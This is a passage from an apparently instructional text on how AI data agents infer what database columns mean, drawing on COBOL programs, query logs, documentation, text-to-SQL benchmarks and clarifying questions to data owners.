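Writing the query that split REF into cheque numbers and branch codes required knowing what C and B stand for. An agent can't establish that from the profile or the column names, but it often can from the program that fills the column, because some statement in that program stored each value. That statement shows where the value came from, what the program did to it and under what condition.

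Programs that only read a column are weaker evidence of its meaning than programs that write to it. They show what a programmer thought the value meant, and the programmer may have been wrong. If one program stores cents and another prints the same number as dollars, the column contains cents and the printout is wrong.

### Database reverse engineering

In the 1990s Jean-Luc Hainaut and his colleagues at the University of Namur, in Belgium, developed a method for recovering the description of a database from its declarations, programs, stored values and documents. Henrard, Hainaut and colleagues (1999), in *Data Structure Extraction in Database Reverse Engineering*, call a structure explicit if the schema declares it, and implicit if it exists in practice but nobody declared it. The method has three stages:

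1. Extract the declared structure. Software can do this automatically, but in old file systems each program declares only its own view of a file, so the analyst may have to merge several partial declarations.
2. Recover the undeclared structure from programs, stored values and other sources, then drop technical items such as indexes.
3. Build a conceptual description, in terms of customers and orders instead of files and fields.

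In one example, a customer file has an 80-character field called CUS-DESC, and an order file has a 12-character field called ORD-CUS. The declarations give no further detail. But one program copies CUS-DESC into a variable made up of a 30-character name and a 50-character address, so the field must hold both. The program also looks up a customer code and copies it into ORD-CUS only if the lookup succeeds, so ORD-CUS refers to a customer. In the resulting conceptual description, a customer has a name and an address and can place any number of orders.

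Henrard and colleagues treat each possible structure as a hypothesis that evidence makes more or less probable. Suppose the hypothesis is that column B2 of table B is a foreign key to column A1 of table A:

| Evidence | Effect on the hypothesis |
|---|---|
| B2 has an index | More likely |
| A program stores a B row only after finding a matching A row | More likely |
| A view joins the tables on B2 = A1 | More likely |
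| One B2 value in a million has no match in A1 | Less likely, but perhaps a data error |
| Half the B2 values have no match | Rejected |
| A program never connects the two columns | No change, since it may not need the link |

They count the unmatched values with this query:

```sql
SELECT COUNT(*) FROM B WHERE B2 NOT IN (SELECT A1 FROM A);
```

An agent that runs this query on an old database should first exclude nulls from A1, because in SQL a single null there makes the count 0.

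The rule about half the values would wrongly reject the link from REF to the branches, so the agent has to split an overloaded column before applying the rule.

Henrard and colleagues leave the final decision to the analyst and don't say how much each piece of evidence should change the probability. They also warn that no source is complete. A program may omit a check because another system has already checked its input, and a column may look like a key only because the table is small.

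They thought nobody could automate the whole process, but they wanted tools to narrow the search because some companies had more than 10,000 programs and 500 tables. Any table may be related to any other, so ten times as many tables can take up to 100 times as much work. An agent can now do much of the reading, but it still needs to note declared and inferred structure separately. *Specification-Driven Data Architecture Reconstruction* (2026) also makes this distinction.

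### Following a field through the code

The agent starts by finding every program that writes or reads the field. Searching for the column's name finds many of them, but misses programs that copy a whole record, select all columns with an asterisk, or build their queries at run time, so the agent also needs to search for the table and the record.

The agent can then follow the data flow, the path a value takes from one variable to another. A dependency graph shows this with a point for each variable and a line between two variables if the program assigns one to the other or compares them. If AMT passes through three variables and ends up under the report heading "Total, USD", the heading is evidence of what AMT means, even though the two never appear in the same statement.

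Long programs need a further step, called slicing, which Mark Weiser introduced around 1980. A slice contains only the statements that might affect a chosen variable at a chosen point. Henrard and colleagues give a nine-line program that asks for a customer number, prints the customer's name, adds up the customer's orders and prints the total. The slice for the name has three lines, which ask for the number, read the record and print the name. The slice for the total has eight lines, so slicing doesn't always save much reading.

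An analyst who slices a program to check a foreign key can also find rules they weren't looking for, such as range checks and special cases, because the slice includes every statement that influences the field.

### PAYHIST's two layouts in COBOL

Suppose that an agent finds the program that copied PAYHIST from an old payment file, and a routine from a monthly report. These are the relevant parts, also invented:

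```cobol
01  PAY-REC.
    05  POST-DT     PIC 9(8).
    05  AMT         PIC 9(9).
    05  TRN-CD      PIC X.
    05  REF-DATA    PIC X(6).
    05  REF-C REDEFINES REF-DATA.
        10  CHQ-NO  PIC 9(6).
    05  REF-B REDEFINES REF-DATA.
        10  BR-CODE PIC 9(3).
        10  FILLER  PIC X(3).
01  WS-DOLLARS      PIC 9(9)V99.
```

LOAD-REF.
    IF TRN-CD = "C"
        MOVE CHQ-NO TO OUT-REF
    ELSE
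        MOVE BR-CODE TO OUT-REF
    END-IF.

CONVERT-AMT.
    IF POST-DT >= 20120101
        COMPUTE WS-DOLLARS = AMT / 100
    ELSE
        MOVE AMT TO WS-DOLLARS
    END-IF.
```

PIC gives a field's format. 9(6) means six digits, X(6) means six characters of any kind, and V marks the position of a decimal point. The two REDEFINES lines lay out the same six characters in two ways, as a six-digit number or as a three-digit number followed by filler. LOAD-REF uses TRN-CD to choose between them and puts the result in OUT-REF, which becomes the REF column. This agrees with the profile, where C rows had six digits and B rows had three.

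A programmer could have reused CHQ-NO and BR-CODE too, so their names don't prove what they hold. The agent can check by tracing where else the fields are used. If another program uses BR-CODE to look up records in the branch file, that is better evidence than the name that the field holds a branch code.

LOAD-REF also never mentions B. It treats every code except C as a branch payment, and only the profile shows that B is the one other code in use. The agent should record both facts, since a third code would cause the same problem here as in the shorter mapping query.

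CONVERT-AMT divides amounts from 1 January 2012 onward by 100 and leaves earlier amounts unchanged, which explains the hundredfold jump. Applying this rule to the whole table gives the true total. The fixed divisor also makes a switch to yen very unlikely, since converting yen would require an exchange rate.

But CONVERT-AMT only reads the amounts, so it shows what the report's programmer believed about them. The agent should also look for the program that writes AMT. If that program switched to cents a week later than planned, or if clerks backdated some payments, the rows around the new year may not follow the rule.

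The declarations matter as much as the statements. If WS-DOLLARS were declared without the V99, the same division would drop the cents and turn a payment of 150 cents into one dollar.

COBOL programmers can also name a code value, with a line such as `88 ORDER-SHIPPED VALUE 3`. The PAYHIST programs have no such line for STAT. They copy the 7 from one file to the next, so its meaning is still unknown.

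### Inferring rules from a running program

When the code is too tangled to follow, an agent can run it on test data and observe the values. Daikon, which Michael Ernst and his colleagues began developing at the University of Washington in the late 1990s, does this systematically. It records the variables at chosen points, such as the start and end of each procedure, over many runs. It then checks a list of possible rules, such as "x is never zero" or "x is less than y", and discards any that a run contradicts. The remaining rules, called likely invariants, were true every time the program reached that point in those runs.

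Some rules survive by luck, so Daikon estimates how probable that is. Suppose a variable can take r different values, all equally likely, and one of them never appears in n runs. The probability of that happening by chance is

(1 − 1/r)ⁿ.

With ten possible values, this is 12% after 20 runs and 0.5% after 50. But business codes are rarely equally likely, and a status that occurs in one payment out of 1,000 would be absent from 50 runs about 95% of the time.

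For PAYHIST, traces of LOAD-REF would show that OUT-REF always equals CHQ-NO when TRN-CD is C, and BR-CODE when TRN-CD is B. A profile of the finished table can't show this, because the table doesn't record which field each number came from. Daikon's usual tools handle languages such as Java and C, so a COBOL program would need its own tracing. The agent should run the program only on a copy, since a program that posts payments may post them again.

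### What queries and views add

Many databases keep a log of the queries that people and programs have run. They also store views, or saved queries. Both show how people join tables, which values they search for and which rows they habitually leave out. For example, PAYHIST's owner might have this view:

```sql
CREATE VIEW OPEN_ITEMS AS
SELECT * FROM PAYHIST
WHERE END_DT = DATE '9999-12-31' AND STAT <> 7;
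```

The name and the first condition together show that the remote date marks an open item. The view's second condition excludes status 7, which would make sense if that status marked disputed payments, but also if it marked any of several other kinds of payment.

Logs can also reveal joins that a search for keys would miss. The method in *Scalable Join Inference for Large Context Graphs* (2026) looks for links between primary and foreign keys, and scores an F1 of 81% on the BIRD databases. It performs poorly on BEAVER, a benchmark of company-style databases, because many joins there don't follow keys.

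A practice that is common in query logs can still be wrong, because analysts copy each other's queries, errors included. A dashboard that refreshes every hour also logs one person's query 8,760 times a year. An agent should therefore group identical queries and count the people who wrote them, not the number of runs.

An agent can infer a wrong rule even from correct queries. Suppose that 900 of 1,000 logged queries correctly divide AMT by 100, but all 900 cover only recent years. An agent that concludes "AMT is in cents" will misread 3,000 older rows. It needs to keep each calculation together with the filters from the same query.

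### How much query logs help

Researchers have used logs this way since at least 2019, when *Bridging the Semantic Gap with SQL Query Logs in Natural Language Interfaces* presented Templar, a system that used them to match the words in a question to columns and to choose joins. Recent results are encouraging, but several provide less evidence about logs than they first appear to.

The most direct test is a master's thesis, *Query-Log-Informed Schema Descriptions and their Impact on Text-to-SQL* (Egorova, 2025), written with the database company MotherDuck. Egorova had a language model write descriptions of tables and columns from past queries, then measured how much the descriptions helped models write new queries. The gain was 1.5% to 3% on BIRD and up to 10% on a company's own data. MotherDuck's web page of the same title reports a gain of up to 16% on the company data. It also gives the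 example of a chemistry database whose past queries show that the column bond_type holds "=", "#" and "-". A model without that information might search for "double" and find nothing.

In *Automatic Metadata Extraction for Text-to-SQL* (2025), Shkapenyuk, Srivastava and colleagues examine three sources of descriptions: profiles of the data, query logs, and explanations that a language model writes for SQL queries. They report from decades of experience that understanding a database's contents is the hardest part of writing queries, and that even the experts who could document a database often don't know many aspects of it. Their system, which used GPT-4o without special training, ranked first on the BIRD benchmark for several periods between September 2024 and May 2025. BIRD supplies no query logs for its test databases, so the winning entry used only profiles. Its ranking is therefore good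 evidence that profiling helps, but doesn't show whether query logs do.

Akgül, Kapahi and Muppidi (2026), in *Schema-Free Text-to-SQL*, went further and gave a model no schema documentation. A language model extracted the joins from about 500,000 past queries on 240 of Amazon's most used tables and wrote a description of each table. It then listed the business concepts in each description, such as "employee" or "time off". This produced a network of tables with 1,847 joins, in which frequently used joins are weighted more heavily.

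When a user asks a question, the system extracts its concepts and looks for tables that share them:

concept score = concepts shared with the table ÷ concepts in the question

A question about the approval rate for shift swaps at each facility has three concepts, so a table whose description covers shift swaps and facilities but not approval rates scores two-thirds. The system also uses general similarity of meaning and similar past queries. It then follows known joins from the best tables, up to five steps, to find other tables that the query may need.

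Two data engineers compared the new system's queries with those of a simpler system that chose tables by similarity of meaning alone. Without knowing which system had written which query, they preferred the new one in 70% of cases and the simpler one in 10%. The test had only 35 questions, and a language model wrote 25 of them. Both systems had the same descriptions, so the comparison shows that the network helps to find the right tables, but not whether the descriptions taken from the logs were correct.

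The paper's other main result comes from BEAVER, which also has no query logs, so Akgül and colleagues built the network from its schema files. There, 95.7% of the new system's queries ran without an error, compared with 60.8% for the simpler system, but a query that runs can still be wrong. On the 114 questions with essentially one right answer, a model acting as judge preferred the human-written query 65% of the time and the system's query 26%.

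### OpenAI's data agent

OpenAI has built an agent that combines code and queries with what its staff know. Xu, Suresh and Tang (2026), in *Inside OpenAI’s in-house data agent*, explain that the company's data platform has about 70,000 datasets and more than 3,500 users. One user complained of spending "tons of time" working out how similar tables differ, since some include logged-out users and others don't. The agent draws on six layers of context:

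| Layer | What it contains |
|---|---|
| Table usage | Column names and types, which tables feed which, past queries |
| Human annotations | Experts' descriptions and warnings |
| Codex enrichment | Facts from the code that builds and uses each table |
| Institutional knowledge | Company chats and documents |
| Memory | Corrections saved from earlier conversations |
| Runtime context | Live queries on the tables themselves |

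For the third layer, OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, searches the company's code for the programs behind popular tables. It records each table's purpose, grain and primary keys, how often new data arrives, and which other tables could be used instead. A daily process combines these notes with the first two layers, and the data agent retrieves only the relevant parts when someone asks a question.

Xu and colleagues conclude that a table's "true meaning lives in the code that produces it". A good argument for this is that a program may drop logged-out users before it stores anything. The line that drops them is in the code, but no profile of the finished table can reveal that they are missing, and past queries may not either.

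The company has published almost no evidence for the claim. Its only comparison uses one question, about daily users of an image feature. The agent was still working after 22 minutes and 41 seconds without its memory layer, and finished in 1 minute and 22 seconds with it. This comparison measures the memory layer's effect on speed and doesn't test the code layer. OpenAI regularly tests the agent on questions with hand-written reference queries but gives no scores, with or without the code layer. Its statement that the layers together are "dramatically reducing errors" is therefore unsupported by published results.

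Code shows how a program should fill a table, but not when part of that process has stopped working. In one of the company's own examples, a user asked why use of a feature had dipped in December, and the agent answered that a logging fault had begun on 13 November 2025 and some events had gone uncounted. Xu and colleagues credit this kind of knowledge to the layer of chats and documents.

LinkedIn has built a similar system, which indexes table descriptions, query logs, internal wikis and code, according to *Text-to-SQL for Enterprise Data Analytics* (2025).

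### What language models recover from COBOL

COBOL is harder for language models than the code of a modern data platform, partly because their training data contains so little of it. Lin, Jiang and colleagues (2026) report in *CoSTAR* that COBOL makes up less than 0.02% of The Stack v3, a large public collection of code. To get more examples, they had a model write COBOL programs for about 10,900 programming exercises and kept the 3,764 that compiled and passed their tests. They used these programs to train small models to summarise COBOL sections, the named blocks into which programmers divide the code.

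Their experiments support reading declarations along with statements. On 120 public sections, one trained model's summaries scored 14.9 out of 100 for similarity to those by experienced engineers when the model was given only the section. The score rose to 17.3 when the declarations of the fields involved were added, and to 20.1 with an explanation of each field as well. This measure compares wording, so it is only a rough guide to whether a summary is right.

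A better guide is a test on 200 sections from companies' business systems. Three engineers, each with more than ten years of COBOL experience, rated the summaries from 1 to 4 without knowing which model had written them. For accuracy, the small trained model averaged 3.20 and a much larger general model already in use at the company averaged 3.06, where 3 means "mostly accurate, with only minor imprecision". Summaries this accurate can help an engineer find the right section, but an agent would need to check the code itself before changing records.

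Lin and colleagues instruct the model that explains the fields not to infer any business meaning that the code doesn't state. Its explanation can give the length of BR-CODE (three digits) and what would overflow it, but not what a branch is. Lin and colleagues also don't guess at missing declarations, which COBOL programs often keep in separate files called copybooks.

In *AgentModernize*, Ahmed and Galib (2026) tested whether a model can find the business rules in old code. They wrote eight programs of 195 to 310 lines, seven about telecommunications and one about banking, with 106 rules in all. Of these, 42 were implicit, meaning a reader could infer them only from things like default values and error handling. GPT-4o-mini found an average of 92.3% of each program's rules, and 90.2% of the rules it listed were on the answer key. It missed three of the 13 rules in the fault-handling program,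 all involving time limits inside nested conditions.

Those figures may overstate how well the model did. Another model, GPT-4o, drafted the answer key from the same code and one person then edited it, so the key may be missing rules that models tend to overlook. The programs are also short and artificial. However, the model lost precision on one program by listing 25 rules when the key had 12, and Ahmed and Galib considered the extra rules plausible.

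The system then had to rebuild each program in Python from the rules, and the new versions passed 23% of their tests. Some of the generated code didn't run at all, so the failures don't necessarily mean that the model misinterpreted the rules. With the newer GPT-5.3-codex, the pass rate was 7.8%. The result for finding rules is more relevant to an agent that only needs to interpret a column.

### When the code is misleading or missing

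Old systems are full of dead code, which no longer runs. An agent that finds a routine dividing AMT by 1,000 should check whether any scheduled job still calls it before trying to resolve the contradiction. Job schedules, execution logs and the code's change history can help with this check. But the agent also needs to know when each program ran, because a dead program may have written rows that are still in the table. The program that stored PAYHIST's amounts before 2012 may have been out of use for years, but it is still the best evidence for what those 3,000 rows mean.

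Several programs may write to the same column using different conventions. Suppose the main office switched to cents in January 2012 but one branch's program went on storing dollars until March. Reading either program alone would not explain the whole column, and a rule based only on the date would make that branch's payments for those two months look a hundred times too small. If another column records which program wrote each row, it can serve as a second discriminator. If not, the agent can profile the two months by branch, though some rows may fit both readings. Henrard and colleagues found a similar conflict when two programs divided the same field in different ways, and they left it to the analyst to resolve.

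Sometimes the source code is missing because the company lost it or a vendor never supplied it. The agent can still examine views and procedures stored in the database, or run the compiled program on a test copy of the database. If that isn't possible, it should record that it has not seen the program that writes the field, so later users don't mistake its guess for a finding.

Complete code shows what a program does, which may differ from what its programmers intended. Ahmed and Galib describe a telecommunications system that blocked orders on suspended accounts but had an undocumented exemption. The exemption had been in use for 15 years when a translation into a newer language dropped it. The code would be the same whether the exemption was a deliberate policy or an old mistake that people had come to rely on.

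Henrard and colleagues, for example, describe the nine-line program in their paper as displaying the total of a customer's orders. The record has room for ten quantities, but the loop starts at 1 and stops when the counter reaches 10, before adding the tenth. If a program like this had stored its totals in a column, an agent should describe the column as the sum of the first nine quantities, because that is what it contains. The people who own the data should decide whether to correct the totals.

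## Consulting documents and asking people

None of the programs behind PAYHIST defines the 7 in STAT, but a data dictionary, policy memo or support ticket might. If none does, somebody at the company may still know what it means.

### Finding a definition that applies

Dictionaries usually list codes, memos announce rules, and tickets record faults and exceptions. An agent can treat all three in the same way:

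1. Find the definition. The agent should search for the business term and the code as well as the column name, because a memo about late payments may never mention STAT.
2. Check which table and which period the definition covers.
3. Look for a later statement that replaces it.
4. Apply it to the codes actually stored, including empty values and any code the document leaves out.

Suppose the agent finds a dictionary for the company's refunds table, where status 7 means "voided". "Voided" is then a reasonable guess for status 7 in PAYHIST, since the same programmers may have used one list for both tables, but the dictionary doesn't cover PAYHIST. Similarly, if a closed ticket reports that some payments received the wrong status in 2014, the agent still has to check whether anyone corrected the stored rows or only the program.

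Notes on value formats, coverage and what each row represents can help an agent much more than explanations of column names. Huang, Damalapati and Wu (2023), in *Data Ambiguity Strikes Back*, tested GPT-4 on 45 questions about football and crime records. To find which year had the most matches, for example, an agent has to choose between two tables that list matches. It needs to know that one covers only 2009 to 2013 and that each row of the other is a single match. After the researchers reworded the questions to remove ambiguity, GPT-4 answered 57.8% correctly from the schema alone. Explanations of the column names added only 2.2 percentage points, but the notes on formats, coverage and rows raised the score to 86.7%. The researchers wrote those notes partly by studying the reference answers, so a data dictionary written without knowing the questions would probably help less.

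### SynthCorp

*SynthCorp* (Zhang, Garg and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents can find and use such documents themselves. The program, built at Google, simulates a company's history. A language model turns a short description of the business into events. Routine events, such as a day's sales, fill the tables, while disruptions change a policy or a table's columns. The program runs the events in date order, so that one event can alter a table, produce a memo and add a term to the glossary. A log hidden from the agents records every operation.

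In one example, a coffee shop starts recording customers' milk choices on the third day. This leaves a frozen copy of the old sales table, a new column that is empty for the first two days, and a memo announcing the change. An agent that reads the memo can tell that the early blanks mean nobody recorded the choice.

The team generated seven sets of company data: a coffee business at three sizes, a music shop, a bank, a logistics firm and an insurer. They come with 256 tasks, about 80% of which require evidence from documents or the data catalog as well as a query. In 64% of the tasks, the documents or glossary also contain an outdated version of a fact the agent needs.

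Three models attempted every task three times at each of four levels of access. The figures are percentages of correct answers:

| Access | Gemma 4 | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Claude Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schema only | 33.3 | 41.9 | 54.6 |
| Schema and the best-matching document | 42.3 | 56.2 | 71.2 |
| Tools to search tables, documents and glossary | 54.6 | 76.6 | 86.6 |
| The files themselves, with a command line | 47.1 | 77.7 | 88.8 |

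A single document raised Opus's score by almost 17 points. Search tools added another 15, though not all of that gain came from reading more documents. At the first two levels, the model had to write its query in one attempt, with a retry if the query failed to run, while at the last two it worked in steps and could look at the data first.

Reading one document is often not enough. In the music shop, revenue excludes purchases by test accounts. It also excludes a six-hour outage, but that rule is in a separate document. Some agents applied the first rule and never found the second. Opus scored 15.5% on this shop's tasks with the schema alone, 42.9% with one document and 94.0% with all the files.

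A retrieved document may even make results worse. On the logistics tasks, Gemma's score fell from 66.7% to 47.4% when it received one, and DeepSeek's fell from 77.2% to 63.2%. With only 19 tasks, the size of the drop is uncertain, but a document about the wrong table or period could easily cause such errors.

Real documents are probably harder to use than those in SynthCorp, where 91% of the facts an agent needs come with the exact name of the table, column or code, and 93% of the documents include fragments of SQL. A real memo might only mention "the old flag" instead of giving the exact name.

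### A Czech bank's codes

The simulated bank uses Czech codes taken from a real bank's schema. In one task, the agent must rank districts by "Net Deposit Inflow". The glossary points to the bank's codebook, which defines the term as credits (PRIJEM) minus debits (VYDAJ and VYBER), excluding loans (UVER) and interest (UROK). The loan and interest codes are in the k_symbol column, which, according to the codebook, is empty for regular transfers.

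A few invented transactions show how the definition works:

| Transaction | Type | k_symbol | Amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salary received | PRIJEM | NULL | 20,000 |
| Loan paid out to the customer | PRIJEM | UVER | 50,000 |
| Interest received | PRIJEM | UROK | 100 |
| Rent paid | VYDAJ | NULL | 8,000 |
| Loan instalment repaid | VYDAJ | UVER | 2,000 |
| Insurance premium paid | VYDAJ | another code | 1,000 |

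The correct inflow is 20,000 − 8,000 − 1,000 = 11,000. An agent that hasn't read the codebook might subtract all the debits from all the credits and get 59,100.

An agent that has read it can still go wrong by writing `k_symbol NOT IN ('UVER', 'UROK')`. In SQL, comparing NULL with anything gives neither true nor false, so this condition drops the salary and the rent. Only the insurance premium remains, and the result is −1,000. The reference query avoids this by turning each NULL into an empty piece of text first:

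```sql
COALESCE(k_symbol, '') NOT IN ('UVER', 'UROK')
```

The code UVER is also overloaded. It marks a loan paid out by the bank when the transaction is a credit, and a loan repayment when it is a debit. Net Deposit Inflow excludes both, but an agent that adds up repayments has to use the transaction type to separate them.

### The loyalty-tier task

One task for the largest coffee company calls for a summary as of 21 August 2026, including the number of Bronze members in its loyalty program. On 26 August the company moved some members to different tiers and overwrote the old values, so the members table shows 880 Bronze members, the number after the change. The right answer is 826, which the agent can get from a history table that records when each tier assignment began and ended.

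Opus gave the wrong answer, 880, in all 12 runs, although it got the other seven columns of the summary right every time. It used a current value for a past date, which it could have avoided by checking which period the members table covers. The history table appeared in its search results in two runs, but Opus didn't query it in either. DeepSeek also failed all 12 times.

The first draft of the reference answer was also 880. The team checks such drafts by having several language models with access to the hidden log debate each answer. The models traced the difference to the event of 26 August and corrected the answer.

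Zhang and colleagues argue that the reference answers are correct because strong agents closely agree with them. This case weakens that argument, since Opus and the draft agreed on this task and were both wrong. The log is better evidence because the agents never see it.

Many of the remaining failures were only differences in format. With access to all the files, Opus failed 11.2% of its runs, but in 56% of those it had the right numbers and presented them differently, such as with names instead of identifiers. The team reports that counting these runs as correct raises Opus's score to 94%, although these figures imply about 95%. For DeepSeek, format accounted for 61% of the failures, and the adjusted score is 90%.

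### Whom to ask

When no document settles a field's meaning, the agent has to ask someone. It should take ambiguities in the question to the user, and ambiguities in the data to whoever owns the data, such as the team that maintains the program or the clerks who enter the values. Huang and colleagues point out that the person asking a question is often not the one who provides the data, and may not know its hidden assumptions. For example, a manager who wants last month's payments can say whether "last month" means the calendar month, but may never have heard of STAT.

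Their experiment shows that an agent may need both documentation and clearer questions. GPT-4 answered 26.7% of the original questions correctly from the schema alone. Adding documentation raised this to 33.3%, clarifying the questions raised it to 57.8%, and doing both raised it to 86.7%. Some of the difficulty was trivial, because the original questions didn't state which columns the answer should contain. When the researchers clarified only the columns, GPT-4 with documentation scored 64.6%.

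### Choosing a question by expected information gain

A person's time is limited, so the agent should choose its questions carefully. Expected information gain measures how much an answer would reduce the agent's uncertainty, on average. It relies on entropy, a measure of how uncertain the agent is among several readings with probabilities p:

H = −Σ p × log₂ p

Entropy, measured in bits, is 0 when one reading is certain and 2 when four readings are equally likely. The expected gain from a question is the entropy before the answer minus the average entropy after it, with each possible answer weighted by its probability.

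Suppose the agent considers four readings of STAT 7: voided (0.4), pending (0.3), disputed (0.2) and test entry (0.1). The entropy is 1.85 bits. Here are two questions it could put to the data's owner:

| Question | Answer | Probability | Readings left | Entropy left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can a row leave this status later? | Yes | 0.5 | pending 0.60, disputed 0.40 | 0.97 |
| | No | 0.5 | voided 0.80, test entry 0.20 | 0.72 |
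| Are these test entries? | Yes | 0.1 | test entry | 0 |
| | No | 0.9 | voided 0.44, pending 0.33, disputed 0.22 | 1.53 |

The first question leaves an average of 0.85 bits of uncertainty, so it yields 1.85 − 0.85 = 1 bit of information. The second leaves 1.38 bits and yields 0.47. An open question, "What does 7 mean?", would yield all 1.85 bits if the owner remembered the answer. The agent may not need to ask anyone the first question, since comparing two backups of the table could show whether rows ever leave status 7.

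A question that yields fewer bits of information can be the more useful one. Suppose the company must report every real payment to a regulator, whatever its status, and the agent is about to include the status-7 rows. Including them is correct if status 7 means voided, pending or disputed, but not if it marks test entries. Leaving out real payments would cost the company $300 to correct, and reporting test entries would cost $1,000.

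Without asking, the agent should include the rows, because the expected cost is 0.1 × $1,000 = $100, compared with 0.9 × $300 = $270 for leaving them out. The 1-bit answer to the first question is worth nothing here because it doesn't change this decision. If a row can leave the status, the rows aren't test entries and the agent should include them. If it can't, the agent should still include them, because the expected cost is 0.2 × $1,000 = $200, compared with 0.8 × $300 = $240 for leaving them out. The 0.47-bit answer saves the expected $100 because it shows the agent which action is right in every case.

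*Interactive Text-to-SQL via Expected Information Gain for Disambiguation* (Qiu, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that uses expected information gain to clarify ambiguous requests. A model writes several candidate queries with a probability for each, and the system finds where they differ. It asks about the difference with the highest expected gain and discards the queries the answer rules out. It repeats this until one query is likely enough or no differences remain.

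In one example, a request to list employees "who joined after 2020 in sales" has four candidate interpretations, with probabilities of 0.4, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.2. Three cover only the sales department, and one of the 0.2 candidates also includes marketing, so asking about the department would yield 0.72 bits of information. Asking whether people who joined during 2020 count is the better question, because the candidates split 0.6 to 0.4 on it and the answer would yield 0.97 bits.

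The team tested this on 290 questions for which the model gave its best query a probability below 0.7. The method answered 76.6% correctly, compared with 73.4% for a version that treated all possible answers as equally likely, a difference of nine questions. Choosing questions at random scored 70.1%, although the paper's breakdown by difficulty implies 67.5%.

The method can only choose among readings the model has already generated. If 7 meant "disputed" but the agent's list left that out, the agent might ask whether 7 means voided, pending or a test entry, and none of those options would be correct. Any question that lists options should therefore also allow "something else" and "I don't know".

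### Whether agents ask enough

*BIRD-INTERACT* (Huo, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tests how well models talk to a user while they work. It makes 900 tasks ambiguous by using vague wording and by deleting entries from a knowledge base. For example, one knowledge base defines "urgent care" by a score called AVS, and AVS by two other measures. Without the definition of AVS, the agent can't connect "urgent care" to the data unless it asks the user. The deleted entries are the part of the benchmark that most resembles an undocumented field.

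A language model plays the user. Ordinary simulated users often answered questions they should have refused, such as requests for the solution, and failed on up to 67.4% of these questions. Classifying each question before answering it cut the failure rate to as little as 2.7%. To simulate a user's limited patience, the conversational version by default lets a model ask one question for each ambiguity plus three more.

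GPT-5, one of the strongest models at the time, completed 8.67% of the 600 main tasks in conversation and 17.00% when it worked freely as an agent. It did much better when the team gave it the clarifications that two other models had obtained, so its weak questions had held it back. The agents spent 61% of their actions submitting queries or asking the user, even though these actions used the most budget, and explored the schema and knowledge base comparatively little. These results are from 2025, and newer models would probably do better.

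More recent evidence suggests that models often don't notice that they need to ask. In *ABISS* (Sullutrone, Sala and colleagues, 2026), ten models classified about half of the ambiguous questions as answerable. When told what kind of ambiguity to expect, they scored 20.3% on one dataset without asking, 64.6% when they could ask, and 72.4% when they received the clarification in advance. Most of the gap between the last two scores came from conversations in which the models didn't ask.

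Sullutrone and colleagues also found that the models tend to make the same assumption. Where at least five of them favoured one reading without asking, 94% favoured the same one. An agent therefore can't detect an ambiguity just by checking whether several models agree.

An agent that doesn't ask about an ambiguity can still answer correctly if it happens to assume the right meaning. In *Beyond Correctness*, Li, Gong and colleagues (2026) tested Claude Opus 4.8 on 171 of the smaller BIRD-Interact tasks, which averaged 3.6 ambiguities each. They chose only tasks the model could solve when given full information, so that failures would mostly reflect missing information. Left to itself, the model answered 74.3% correctly, but in more than half of those cases it had not asked about every ambiguity and had happened to assume correctly.

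Telling the model to ask more questions raised its accuracy from 64.9% with two questions to 88.9% with ten. But the later questions were less useful. Of the roughly ten questions in the longest version, an average of 2.9 concerned unimportant details, 1.8 had no answer, and 4.8 concerned real ambiguities. The average task contains fewer than 4.8 ambiguities, so some questions must have been about the same one.

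The researchers then asked the model to plan its questions first. It planned 4.1 on average but asked only 3.3, often because a few answers had made it confident enough to start writing the query. Their remedy, PlanPool, keeps the questions in a list outside the conversation. The model may add or drop questions, but it can't submit an answer until the list is empty. The first three columns of figures are percentages:

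| Method | Correct answers | Ambiguities asked about | Correct, with every ambiguity asked about | Questions per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model decides freely | 74.3 | 73.9 | 33.9 | 2.3 |
| Model told to plan | 79.5 | 80.8 | 42.1 | 3.3 |
| PlanPool | 81.3 | 87.5 | 49.1 | 4.2 |

PlanPool answered about three more tasks correctly than ordinary planning did. On a second set of 225 tasks, it scored 67.1%, the same as the model on its own, although it asked about many more of the ambiguities. Its main benefit is that fewer answers rest on an unchecked guess, which matters if someone reuses the query or the agent saves the assumption.

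### Questions that experts can answer easily

The form of a question affects how much an expert can contribute. *ISEE* (Tian, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents a system from Purdue University, Adobe and the University of Wisconsin–Madison that helps experts describe database fields. The system scores the current description, then collects knowledge in two ways. It asks short clarification questions, for example about a field's purpose or its relationship to another field. It also proposes questions that the field might help to answer, and the expert picks the right ones.

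In one case, a field named purchases.value had only the description "Value". The expert explained that it held a sum of money for each transaction and confirmed that it could be used to calculate the average purchase per customer. The new description also distinguished the field from the total price of an order. With this description, when a user asked about revenue from purchases, the query system added up purchases.value instead of the order totals it had used before.

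Eight people who work with such descriptions tried ISEE. Each memorised the meanings of four fields, then spent three minutes describing each field with a different tool. Reviewers who didn't know which tool had produced which description rated them from 1 to 7. Descriptions from ISEE averaged 6.2, compared with 4.5 for ChatGPT, 4.0 for choosing among ready-made descriptions and 3.2 for writing by hand. The participants rated the usefulness of checking the proposed questions at 4.29 out of 5, and that of answering clarification questions at 2.71. Some found it inefficient to answer so many.

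For STAT 7, an agent could therefore ask, "Should these payments count towards the money we received last month?" The data's owner may find this easier than defining the code, and the answer settles how to write that query. But it may not settle what the code means, since the owner might answer "no" for voided, pending and disputed payments alike.

Tian and colleagues also ran a larger test, in which a language model played the expert. With the original BIRD descriptions, GPT-4o wrote correct queries for 52.22% of 1,534 questions. Descriptions improved by a model working alone raised this to 54.95%, and ISEE's descriptions raised it to 61.40%. However, the simulated expert had information from the benchmark's questions and correct queries. ISEE never saw this information directly, but the expert's answers could pass it on, so the gain may be larger than a real expert would provide.

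### Interruptions, assumptions and faulty memories

Each question interrupts someone, and an agent may have to wait hours for an answer. It can avoid some interruptions by working out the result under each likely meaning of the data. If the result barely changes, the agent doesn't need to ask. Otherwise, it can use the most likely meaning and state the assumption beside the result: "This total leaves out 40 payments with status 7, which I have assumed are voided. Including them would add $5,580." This works well for a draft report, which someone can easily correct. It is riskier when the agent changes records. The more harm a mistake could do, the surer the agent must be before acting without asking.

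Stating an assumption protects the user only if the user can tell when it is wrong. A manager who asks for the "best customers", meaning those who spend the most, will notice if the agent says it took the phrase to mean those with the most orders. But the same manager may not know whether status 7 means voided, and will probably accept whatever the agent assumed. The agent should therefore also send its assumptions about what a field means to the data's owner, even if it doesn't wait for a reply.

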